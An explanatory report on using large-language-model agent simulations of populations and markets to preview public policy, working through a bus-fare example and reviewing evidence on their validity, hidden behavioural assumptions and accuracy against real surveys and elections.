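# Misuse and Validity of Language-Model Simulations Used in Policy

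## How language models are used to simulate populations and markets

In a language-model simulation of a population, a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, answers or acts as each of many people. Companies use such simulations to guess how customers will respond to a product. Economists and political scientists use them to try out experiments before paying human subjects, and a growing number of researchers and firms offer them as a way to preview the effects of a public policy. A simulated trial of a tax or a fare can finish in minutes, while a real one takes months and affects people who never agreed to it.

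These simulations are made up of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that is given a role, some information and sometimes a memory, and that repeatedly acts or answers in that role. A simulation may contain ten agents or several hundred thousand, and they may represent voters, shoppers, firms or traders.

### A bus fare, step by step

Suppose a city wants to know how many riders it would lose if it raised its bus fare from $2.00 to $2.50. This example follows the steps used in published simulations.

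The modeller begins by choosing a population: current riders only, or everyone in the city who might ride. It would be simpler to ask a language model outright what people would do, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, explain why that goes wrong. Models learn from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any city. Their remedy splits the problem in two. If V is a behaviour (voting one way, or giving up the bus) and B is a person's background, then

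P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The language model estimates P(V | B), the probability that a person with a given background behaves in a particular way. A census or representative survey supplies P(B), how common that background is, and can correct only that factor. If the model misjudges how a low-paid night worker responds to an extra fifty cents, accurate census data will not fix the error.

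Each line of the sample then becomes a persona, a description of a person included in the prompt (the text given to the model). Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, with sentences such as "Financially, I am upper-class." A persona for the bus question might be a 58-year-old hospital cleaner who earns $31,000, owns no car and changes buses on the way to a 5 a.m. shift. If the modeller leaves out car ownership, the model has to infer it. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026), a paper from the consultancy PwC, also gives each persona a tolerance for risk and a level of trust in institutions.

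The environment is everything outside the agents that they can perceive, such as the fare, the timetable, the price of parking, and a news item about the fare increase. The rules determine which actions an agent can take (ride, drive, walk, or stay at home) and their consequences. For example, a bus might hold sixty people, and the operator might drop an evening route if boardings fall below a set number. In a simulated market, the rules would also cover how buyers' and sellers' orders are matched and how prices are set.

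A language model has no information from earlier calls unless the program includes it in the prompt. A simulation that covers many months therefore needs a memory. Without one, a simulated resident who buys a car in March may act in April as if they had never bought it. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation platform from Fudan University and partner institutions that shows each agent its own last eight actions by default.

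In the simplest arrangement, the program puts one question to each persona and collects the replies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains that this method treats each call to the model as one draw from the range of answers that people of that description would give, but the paper disputes that the calls behave like draws. A simulation that runs through time repeats a cycle instead. In SocioVerse2, the program first updates the environment with any changes scheduled for that step, such as a new fare. Each agent then receives its own view of its surroundings and chooses an action. The program carries out all the actions together and records everything.

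Finally, the modeller adds up the results, giving more weight to agents who represent more people. The raw total may not match anything a city measures, so some modellers calibrate the simulation, adjusting its output to match known data. Koaik and colleagues fit a straight line for each behaviour, in which the predicted figure is α times the agents' average, plus β, clipped to a sensible range. Suppose the agents gave an average probability of 0.60 of taking the bus in a month when 30% of residents rode, and 0.50 in a snowy month when 26% did. The line through those two points has α = 0.4 and β = 0.06. If the agents' average under the $2.50 fare is 0.55, the calibrated forecast is 28%, a loss of two percentage points. However, the line was fitted to a change in weather and may not hold for a change in fare.

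The city wants to know the treatment effect of the fare rise, which is the difference it makes compared with no rise. But the city will see only one of the two outcomes. The other is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the policy the city did not adopt. A simulation can run both policies. SocioVerse2 replays the recorded actions of a run up to a chosen step, then continues one copy with the intervention and one without. Zhang and colleagues attribute every later difference to the intervention alone, though they add that such contrasts hold inside the simulation, under the model's assumptions, and that claims about real causes need outside validation. Attributing every difference to the intervention is slightly too strong, because a language model usually answers with some randomness and the two copies could differ anyway.

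### Silicon samples, digital twins and interacting agents

Modellers combine these steps in three main ways. One is the silicon sample, a set of answers that a language model produces by playing many personas, used in place of a survey sample. The city would put its question once to each of 2,000 personas, without giving any of them information about the others' replies. Argyle and colleagues claim only that the answers may match those of a group, even if no single persona matches a real person.

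A digital twin is meant to answer questions as one particular real person would. Its builder gives the model that person's earlier answers or records. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes twins of more than 1,000 people, built from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The bus operator could build twins of 500 riders in the same way and later compare each twin with the real rider, which is impossible with an invented persona, but it would then hold detailed personal information on all 500. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Koaik and colleagues call a whole simulated population a "social digital twin", and the population in their test consisted of ten invented residents of the United Arab Emirates.

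In a population of interacting agents, each agent's actions change what the others see. If a bus fare rises by fifty cents, for example, some riders leave, the operator cuts the evening service, and people who would gladly have paid the higher fare have no bus home. No survey would pick that up, because it depends on the order of events. These interactions also let an error in the first round of a simulation carry into the second.

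### Rules written by hand

Simulations of interacting populations are much older than language models. In a classical agent-based model, many agents follow rules and interact, and their behaviour together produces a result for the whole group. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which each household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even mild preferences, repeated across a town, produce sharply divided districts. To model bus ridership, a modeller might write a rule that a resident rides whenever the fare plus the value of the time spent is less than the cost of driving, and then look up a figure for the value of time. Anyone can read that rule, object to it and try another. But the modeller has to think of every relevant consideration in advance, which Koaik and colleagues call a knowledge bottleneck.

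An LLM agent replaces the written rule with a prompt and a reply. In SocioVerse2, either a rule or a language model can make an agent's decisions, and both receive the same observation and return one action from the same list. In the platform's simulation of Chicago, a household that decides to move also gives a reason that no programmer wrote, such as "safety offsets low own-group share". The written bus rule already implies what a rider would do at $3.00, but the household's reason is only more generated text, so the modeller has to run the model again to find out what the household would do if conditions changed.

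Simulations that use language models still rely on hand-written rules. The Chicago simulation limits how many households may move in a step and how many a district may take in. In one step that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, 93 households chose to move and 37 did. When the researchers removed the mobility constraints, simulated segregation exceeded the level in the census data. Some simulations combine language-model agents with rule-based ones. For a study of opinion on social media, the platform's designers took 1,000 users and had a language model play the 300 most active and influential, while simple equations updated the attitudes of the other 700.

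### From survey answers to a simulated town

The idea of a silicon sample comes from Argyle and colleagues, who used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American political surveys and had the model answer in that person's place. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, belonging to many groups, and that the right backstory could elicit the biases of a particular group. Critics had previously treated bias as a single defect of a model.

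Economists have developed a similar approach. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first drafted in 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose *Homo silicus* as a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. The researcher gives an agent money, preferences and information, and observes what it does. One of their experiments uses a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% of the original human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 under six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, 100 times for each combination. The agents generally judged larger increases more harshly, and right-leaning agents were less critical. In about half of the combinations all 100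 answers were identical, whereas answers from 100 people would vary. The economists consider this work closer to theory than to empirical research, and say that its results still need confirmation from real people. They also disclose a financial interest in a company that provides tools for such experiments.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) added interaction between agents, placing 25 of them in Smallville, a small on-screen town resembling the game The Sims. Each agent had a running record of its experiences in plain language. When an agent had to act, the program retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. The model also periodically drew general conclusions from the record ("reflection") and turned them into plans for the day. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the invitation spread,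 one agent asked another to go as a date, and several turned up at the right time. In an older game, a programmer would have scripted each of those characters. Park and colleagues wanted the agents to be believable in the way a good cartoon character is, and they did not test whether a real town would behave this way.

Later platforms tried to close that gap with real data, building agents from interviews or matching them to census totals. The newest ones also use AI agents to design the simulation, run it and draft the report.

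### Present scale

SocioVerse2 includes a large simulation of Chicago. Zhang and colleagues grouped the city's 2,654,858 residents into 241 household types, defined by race, income, family and neighbourhood, and from these made 19,235 weighted agents, each representing about 138 people on average. The agents lived in 781 census districts and decided over 15 steps whether to stay or move. A full run took about 275,000 calls to a language model, with some 350 million tokens (word fragments) going in and 20 million coming out, or roughly 70 tokens per reply. To limit the number of calls, the program made one for all households of the same type in the same district, and each household drew its action from the shared result, so the model did not decide separately for each agent. The same platform has simulated 300 manufacturing firms answering a monthly business survey and 600 German car buyers.

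Companies now sell simulations too, some with far more agents than the Chicago study. Three of the Smallville researchers are among the founders of Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), investors valued the firm at $2 billion in July 2026, and the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of its "agentic twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the firm trained its model on interviews with hundreds of people, along with transaction logs and scientific text. These figures don't show how many of the 400,000 twins correspond to one particular person. In *The Simulation Company*, a February 2026 announcement, Simile lists policy changes among the things its clients already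 test, but doesn't say whether these are government or company policies.

Its competitor Aaru builds representative populations of thousands of agents, each with an age, income, zip code and gender, and surveys them in place of people. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru also draws on card purchases and food-delivery orders, and that it simulated all of the nearly two million voters in New York's mayoral primary. Its clients include Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer. Aaru's president did not disclose how the system works.

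MatrAIx's *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents* advertises a population about the size of humanity for testing digital products. Zhang and colleagues, who use a small part of that collection, note that its makers say it does not represent any real population. The makers matched it to the right totals for single traits, such as age or income, but did not match how those traits occur together.

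### Dual-use, validity and evidence

Validity is the degree to which a simulation's output supports a particular conclusion, so the same simulation can be valid for one purpose but not another. The bus model might be a fair guide to which residents have no alternative to the bus but a poor guide to next year's revenue. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical essay on silicon sampling, makes a related distinction between measurements and forecasts. An estimate of next March's boardings is a forecast that the city can check in April. An estimate of the share of residents who oppose the rise today is a measurement of opinion, and there may be no hard count to check it against.

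Evidence should change how confident a person is in a claim. A simulated loss of two percentage points is evidence about the fare only if the model would probably have produced a different figure for different riders. If the model would produce a small loss for any city, the result provides no information about this one, however many agents were simulated.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a workshop paper from April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado identify two basic ways in which simulations of whole societies can hurt people. The first is dual use, which means that a capability can produce both substantial benefit and deliberate harm. For example, someone who means harm can use an accurate simulation. The second is a lack of validity, because an untested simulation can mislead the people who rely on it even when it is well meant. Luo et al. write that without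 validation, a decision tool is hard to tell from a "Magic 8 Ball", a toy that answers any question at random.

In their examples, the same simulation can help or harm the people it represents. A model of the crowd at a large event can show planners where an evacuation would fail, but it can also show an attacker where to do the most damage. A model of how immigrants respond to policy can help a government design better housing and health services, or find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of power between the institution that runs the simulation and the people simulated. If the bus model can identify the riders who would be stranded by a higher fare, it can also identify the districts where a cut in service would meet the least resistance. Better validation would make the model more useful for both purposes, so Luo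 and colleagues ask for conditions on when simulations may inform decisions, as well as better tests.

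## Behavioural assumptions that nobody wrote down or measured

Whether a higher bus fare brings in more money depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in riders divided by the percentage change in the fare. In an invented city, 600 of 1,000 simulated residents ride at a fare of $2.00, which brings in $1,200. The operator tests a 10% increase, to $2.20. When language model A simulates the residents, 582 still ride, a fall of 3%, so the elasticity is -0.3 and revenue rises to $1,280. When model B simulates them, only 480 ride, a fall of 20%, so the elasticity is -2.0 and revenue falls to $1,056.

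At $2.20 the operator needs about 545 riders to match its previous revenue. Model A's result therefore supports the fare rise and model B's is a reason to drop it, although both simulations used the same personas, timetable and question. Nobody chose either elasticity. Adding more agents would not resolve this disagreement, because simulating a million residents with model B would only give a more precise estimate of its elasticity of -2.0.

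A hand-written model can also have the wrong price elasticity, but the number is visible. In an LLM simulation, price sensitivity is usually an unstated behavioural assumption, meaning that the result depends on a claim about how people react that nobody explicitly made.

### Where an unstated elasticity comes from

Some of these assumptions come from the training data. Economists tend to give less weight to what people say than to what they do, and a language model learns from what people write. Horton and colleagues answer that the text also contains records of purchases and candid advice about how to bargain. That answer works better for some choices than for others. People who are furious about a fare rise are more likely to post about it than people who pay the extra twenty cents without thinking, so a model could easily learn a price elasticity that is too large. Horton and colleagues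 trust simulations more when online text covers the setting well.

Post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, can also change how strongly simulated people respond. *MALLES* (2026), a simulated retail economy, trained models on real transactions and reported that this helped them learn price elasticity. Post-training for other purposes can have side effects. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Lin, Yun and colleagues measured how far a leading statement placed before a political survey question shifted the simulated answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, the shift was near zero. They suspect this is because Google trained the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics, though the test used only ten personas. If they are right, a city that used this model to simulate a controversial fare rise might see little reaction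 from residents because of that neutrality training.

Persona wording also introduces behavioural assumptions. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of shops and their customers, labels some buyers as price-sensitive and others as indifferent, then calculates an elasticity for each group. The gap between the groups remained when the prompt neither defined the personas nor framed the price, so the model was turning the modeller's adjectives into quantities. Details that never mention prices can have the same effect. A hospital cleaner on $31,000 a year might give up the bus because she cannot afford it or keep riding because she has no car. The persona doesn't specify which consideration wins, so the model determines it. Horton and colleagues warn that bare demographic labels can produce caricatures when a model poorly represents how the trait affects the decision.

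The options a prompt offers can also largely determine the answer. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model chose diapers 1,000 times at each of a range of Pampers prices. The prompt placed the shopper in a store to buy diapers, which the paper notes may explain the high overall demand. Similarly, a prompt about taking the bus that offers only "ride" and "drive" leaves out residents who would walk, which makes demand look less elastic than it is.

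Results also depend on which option the prompt presents as normal. Horton and colleagues had agents divide a safety budget between highways and cars, and presented each possible split in turn as the current one. Some models strongly favoured the current split, while others barely did. A persona that begins "You usually take the bus" could therefore make agents keep taking the bus with one model but not with another. Models differ in similar ways when they act as traders in simulated markets, and even the format of the prompt can change the outcome of group simulations.

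### Recovering the number from the agents' choices

A modeller who didn't choose an elasticity can still measure the one the simulation contains. The simplest way is to keep the model version, personas and wording the same, ask each persona about several fares in separate calls, repeat each call many times, and calculate the elasticity from the share who ride at each fare.

Varying travel time as well as cost gives more information. If agents split evenly between a $2.00 bus that takes 40 minutes and a $5.00 shared taxi that takes 25, and nothing else about the two matters to them, they are giving up 15 minutes to save $3.00. They value their time at $12 an hour. Comfort and reliability usually do matter, so economists vary both quantities over a grid and fit a curve such as the logit:

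P(bus) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × cost difference + c × time difference))

Here each difference is the value for the bus minus the value for the alternative, a captures everything else about the bus, and b and c measure how strongly cost and time deter people. The value of time is c divided by b. With b = −0.5 per dollar and c = −0.1 per minute, it is $0.20 a minute, again $12 an hour. The elasticity for this curve is b × fare × (1 − P). At a $2.00 fare with 60% riding (P = 0.6), it is −0.4. A modeller would have had to enter these numbers into a classical model, and the operator can now compare them with estimates from its own past fare changes.

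*Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) estimated the value of travel time implied by GPT-4o's choices across every combination of a set of trip types and time–cost trade-offs, and compared it with data on American travellers. The model's choices looked broadly human, but they sometimes varied less with the travel context than people's do, and some of the elasticities were lower. Policy simulations are meant to predict how people respond to changed circumstances, so a good match on the average value of time would not be enough.

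Fitted parameters also need careful interpretation. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains and losses, to the route choices of 3,000 agents. The exponents were 0.4 for time gained and 0.64 for time lost, so doubling the time saved multiplied its value by only about 1.3, while doubling a delay multiplied its weight by about 1.6. According to the paper, the loss-aversion parameter of 1.43 means that a delay weighs 1.43 times as much as an equal gain. In the usual form of the theory, that holds only for a delay of one unit, because the exponents differ. A delay of ten units weighs about 2.5 times as much as an equal gain.

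Even the best current models can badly mispredict how people behave. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, tested thirteen language models on questions built from six large surveys of American households. One question asks how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or give away. The median household answered 5%, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted between 30% and 40%. For a household on $60,000, the survey answer implies spending $300 of the extra $6,000, while the models' predictions imply about $2,000. A finance ministry that used such agents to simulate a tax cut would expect far too much new spending, and could not find the reason in the prompt. The 5% is what households said in a survey, not a record of what they spent, so it is weaker evidence than a field estimate. Still, the models' predictions were at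 least six times as high, and Huang and colleagues found that overestimation was generally largest on questions about reactions to a policy or shock.

### Changing the fare can change the rider

All these methods rely on changing one thing in the prompt and leaving the rest alone. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this is harder than it looks. Real participants' circumstances are already set when they see a price, but the model fills in whatever the prompt omits about a simulated participant using everything in the prompt, including the price. A $2.50 fare might lead it to assume a larger city with expensive parking and frequent buses, because such fares occur in those places.

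In the notation of causal inference, the city wants to know P(ride | do(fare = $2.20)), the probability that someone rides when the operator sets the fare to $2.20. A language model learns mostly from text about the world as it is, so it may return P(ride | fare = $2.20), the probability that someone rides in the kind of place where the fare happens to be $2.20. Suppose, as an invented example, that residents without cars ride with probability 0.9 and car owners with probability 0.4, whatever the fare. At $2.00 the model simulates a city where 40% of residents have no car, and 600 of 1,000 ride. At $2.20 it simulates a denser city where 50% have no car, and 650 ride. The simulation shows 50 more riders at the higher fare because the mix of residents changed, although nobody responded to the fare.

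Gui and Toubia found something similar in practice when they asked GPT-4o mini whether it would buy 40 grocery and household products. They set eleven prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked 50 times at each price. They put the same question to 991 people chosen to represent the American population. People bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when they left out the price of zero. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, it gave a higher price for a competing brand, a higher price on the last shopping trip and a later expiry date as the product's price rose.

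Modellers can specify details that the model would otherwise fill in, but an added detail can then matter more in the simulation than it would in a shop. Adding demographic personas improved the demand curve. But when Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coke if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price. In a longer test, Gui and Toubia expanded the personas from 14 characteristics to 30, and the error first fell and then grew again.

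Their preferred remedy is "unblinding", which means telling the model in the prompt how the experiment works. Here, the model is told that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. Unblinding improved predictions for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 0.532 to 0.397, still about forty percentage points. Training the model on the human survey data helped far more, cutting the error to 0.134 with ordinary prompts and to 0.113 when both training and testing used unblinded ones. Unblinding also limited the harm from irrelevant training data. Adding Amazon purchase records to the training set raised the error to 0.233 with ordinary prompts but only to 0.120 with unblinded ones.

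Unblinding has a drawback, because researchers normally have good reasons for not telling participants what an experiment is about. People who know may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and a shopper who has just read about price randomisation is no longer shopping under ordinary conditions. The comparison is also flawed because the ordinary prompt describes the model as a customer, while the unblinded one describes it as an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new role. An expert forecaster is also hard to use in a simulated town, where the agents are supposed to react to the fare as residents would.

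Horton and colleagues reply that human participants fill in missing details too. In their simulation of an employer hiring a dishwasher, stating a reference wage of $12 made the effect of a minimum wage larger, presumably because the model had been inferring the reference wage from the applicants' demands. A human manager might well do the same. They therefore treat this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a sound result carries over to other settings. That is reasonable for assumptions about a shop or a labour market, but not for changes in the participants themselves, because a real rider's race or citizenship cannot depend on the fare.

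Lin and colleagues tested whether the simulated population changed between versions of an experiment. After each version, they asked the simulated person about fixed traits, such as race, citizenship and political party. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of agents giving each answer. If 40% of agents were Democrats under one condition and 55% under the other, and everyone else was in one other group, it would be 0.15. The measure never reaches zero in a finite sample, but they found substantial differences across several families of models. Adding income, education and other standard demographic details at first made the differences larger for some models, while adding details chosen for the particular question reduced them. The estimated effects also moved as they added details and then settled, which suggests that the shifting population had been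 distorting them. A bus operator could easily run the same check by asking the agents at each fare whether they own a car.

### An instruction about risk

Some modellers try to set a behavioural parameter by writing it into the persona, for example "You are highly risk-averse". In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) examined what such an instruction does inside Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that separates the model's internal activity into features that researchers can label. They selected 7,278 economics-related features from a total of 131,072 and sorted them into 46 topics.

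Chen and colleagues first had the model choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds. They told it to be 10% more risk-averse, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Separately, they left the prompt unchanged and directly strengthened an internal feature linked to caution. Both methods pushed the model towards bonds, but the probability of choosing them changed smoothly with the direct method and jumped with the written instruction. The instruction also changed the model's responses on topics it didn't mention, and the largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion.

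They then offered the model two projects with exactly the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. The first is better however cautious the investor is. The model kept choosing it when they strengthened the internal feature, at every strength they tried. When they used the written instruction instead, the model eventually switched to the $7 million project. Its internal activity related to capital budgeting fell, and activity related to hedging rose. Instructions about risk aversion could also make the model answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices rise or fall as interest rates go up.

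The model may have switched simply because a smaller number can look like the cautious answer. A modeller who compared "cautious" and "ordinary" investors in this way would have attributed the switch to risk aversion, which cannot explain it. These measurements come from one small model. The much larger GPT-5.5 was tested only on choices between a risky and a safe investment. The jumps persisted there even when the instruction changed by a percentage point or so, but it is unknown whether a stronger model would pick the worse project. Directly strengthening a feature requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

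Asking the agent to explain itself is not a reliable way around this problem. Chen and colleagues had the model score how much each topic mattered to its forecasts of fourteen economic variables, then compared the scores with the internal measurements. They found no significant correlation for four of the variables. The reasons that simulated households give for moving house, or that simulated riders give for no longer taking the bus, need the same caution.

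### When the policy changes the behaviour

An elasticity measured correctly under one policy can be wrong under another, because people adjust to what they expect the policy to be. This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Suppose a city has raised its fare by ten cents about once every five years, and riders have complained but paid. If the council then adopts a rule that the fare will rise by ten cents every January, someone who would have accepted a single rise may buy a car because they expect the fare to keep rising.

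The critique is a serious problem for any simulation whose agents follow fixed rules. Horton and colleagues argue that LLM agents are less exposed to it because they can reason about a new environment. They have a point, since an agent whose rule contains only today's fare cannot react to an announcement about next January, while an LLM agent that reads the announcement can start looking at cars. But this only shows that the LLM agent's behaviour changes with the policy, and the city needs it to change about as much as people's behaviour would.

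*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) gives a reason to doubt simulated responses to a new policy. It separates people's preferences and the available technology, which stay the same when a policy changes, from behaviour, which does not. An economist who has written down the preferences can work out how people will behave under a new rule, but a model trained only on behaviour under the old rule cannot predict this. A language model falls between the two. Its training text covers many policies and economic theory, but its agents have no written preferences from which to derive their response to a new policy.

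In HouseholdBench, Claude Fable 5.1 predicted reactions to tax rebates, job losses and other changes with 13.6% less numerical error than a forecast that nobody would react. Its predictions therefore contain some information about policy responses, although the comparison is undemanding and the model tended to predict reactions that were too strong. Huang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on ordinary household behaviour, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how households react to changes. The smaller of the two improved, but its numerical error was still 30% above that of the no-reaction forecast. The larger one's error rose from 4% above that forecast's to 18% above. Averaging sixteen predictions narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

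*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that forecasts can remain useful when the policy change is modest and the forecast is short-range, since the public would take a long time to notice the change. This defence is weaker for LLM agents, because their prompt usually states the change. *EconAgent* (2023), an early simulation of a whole economy with LLM agents, listed realistic responses to subtle policy changes among the features it still lacked. To show that the critique doesn't apply to agents, a modeller would have to estimate their elasticity under both the old rule and the new one, and compare the results with those for people who lived through the change.

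### Writing one assumption down

Some researchers have begun to make behavioural assumptions visible to critics again. Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, did so for energy-saving renovations in Dutch rented housing. Tenants may like the idea of a warmer home but still resist renovation because of the paperwork, the builders, a temporary move or the risk of a higher rent. Economists call such burdens transaction costs. If a persona gives only age and income, the simulation relies on the model's unstated assumptions about these costs.

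The simulation uses twelve tenant types from earlier research. Seven describe what holds a tenant back, such as "Financially Alarmed", and five describe what the tenant hopes to gain. Each simulated tenant gets one type from each group. The prompt also includes a checklist of burdens, uncertainty and personal gains, with instructions to lean positive when the benefits are clear, negative when the costs are clear, and stay neutral when information is lacking. Anyone who thinks real tenants treat uncertainty as a reason to refuse can find that last instruction and change it.

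Xia and colleagues tested the simulation against survey answers from 1,068 tenants, given on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the tenant types or the checklist, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were off by 1.48 points on average. Adding the types cut this error to 1.09, and adding the checklist cut it to 1.03. The lowest error, 0.87, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model they had trained on some of the survey answers.

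A program that always answered 3 would miss by about 0.91 points, according to the paper's breakdown of the answers, 36% of which were a 3. That error is smaller than those of all the versions that Xia and colleagues had not trained on the survey, and close to that of the best version they had trained on it. The survey also asked tenants how much they cared about things like thermal comfort, not whether they had accepted a particular renovation, so the test covers attitudes rather than reactions to a policy.

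The checklist specifies the direction of the assumption, but the model determines its size. Under the checklist, a simulated tenant should lean against a renovation that raises the rent, but it doesn't specify whether €10 a month is enough to make the tenant refuse. A housing association could vary the rent increase in the prompt to find the point at which simulated tenants start refusing, then compare it with the offers its real tenants have accepted or refused.

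## How closely simulated people match real ones

Suppose a city has equal numbers of low-income riders and other riders, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second oppose a fare rise. A simulation in which 50% of each group objects gets the overall average right, but it misses the difference between the groups and predicts individual riders' views no better than chance. A simulation can also get the averages wrong and the effect of a policy right. If 60% of real residents ride at the old fare and 55% at the new one, and the simulation gives 80% and 75%, both of its averages are 20 points too high, but it correctly estimates that the fare rise lowers the share who ride by five points.

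An "accurate" simulation can be one that matches the population average, individual people's answers, the differences between groups, or a treatment effect. A council that wants to know whether most residents support a plan needs only the average. An agency that uses digital twins to decide which households to visit needs the individual answers to be right, and one that wants to know whom a policy would burden needs the group differences. Predicting what a policy would change requires the treatment effect. Policy simulations usually exist to estimate treatment effects, but these have the least evidence because most tests of silicon samples compare survey answers.

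### The average answer

The usual measure for averages is the mean absolute error. The tester finds the size of the gap between the simulated and real percentages for each possible answer, then averages the gaps. If 50% of residents support a plan, 40% oppose it and 10% don't know, and the simulation gives 56%, 38% and 6%, the gaps are 6, 2 and 4 points, so the error is 4 points.

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has run a series of these tests. Silicon samples compete with its product, so it gains if they fail. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the company's attempt to build the strongest silicon sample it could, codenamed THESEUS. The researchers drew 1,000 agents from census records, then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real interviews to give each agent a party, an ideology, a 2024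 vote, a view of the economy and a news habit. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each agent was to give each possible answer to 16 questions, and the researchers compared the totals with the real people's answers.

The error averaged 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, close to the difference a second real poll of 1,000 people would show by chance. It was 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, 11.0 on the federal budget and 9.2 on deportation policy. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional voting intention, and that language models have learned how these are related from thousands of published polls. Answers about the budget depend more on what people happen to know, or on preferences they haven't settled.

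A proposed fare or building rule is more like the budget question than presidential approval. In Verasight's first test, which used the small and now dated GPT-4o mini, the silicon sample favoured the wrong side on whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, and almost none of the simulated respondents said they didn't know. A later test with GPT-5.2 had an error of 14.5 points across 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects.

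Other tests have had better results. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on research led by the London School of Economics and New York University that compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the UK. The synthetic results closely matched those from the human panels. This comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that would otherwise buy answers from one of those panels. But some of these panels rely on volunteers and have errors of their own, so a simulation can match them and still be wrong about the British public.

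Consumer research has produced a similar result. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, a company that would save money if the method worked. The study used 57 surveys, with 9,300 human responses, in which people rated how willing they would be to buy personal-care products. Simulated consumers reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. The study did not compare the simulated answers with actual purchases, so the 90% figure applies to stated intentions.

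Companies that sell simulations also publish accuracy figures. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins, measured against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, and 5 to 6 points for ordinary online panels. The twins' error would be about half that of THESEUS. However, THESEUS's error varied sevenfold between questions, so the choice of questions can easily produce a difference of this size. A language model's training data may also have included the published polls.

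In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that conducts some of the best-known American surveys, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which concludes that synthetic surveys built on digital twins do a poor job of estimating the public mood. Pew has a stake in this question because its reputation rests on interviewing people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) commits the center to surveys answered by "real people, not machines."

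### Fourteen Senate races

When a model forecasts an event that has not happened yet, its training data cannot contain the result, and the result can later be used to check human surveys as well. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the company froze simulated forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million population cells, adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how each persona would vote.

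The simulated margin between the two parties was compared with polling averages from the same day, using root-mean-square error. This measure squares each miss before averaging, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
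| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

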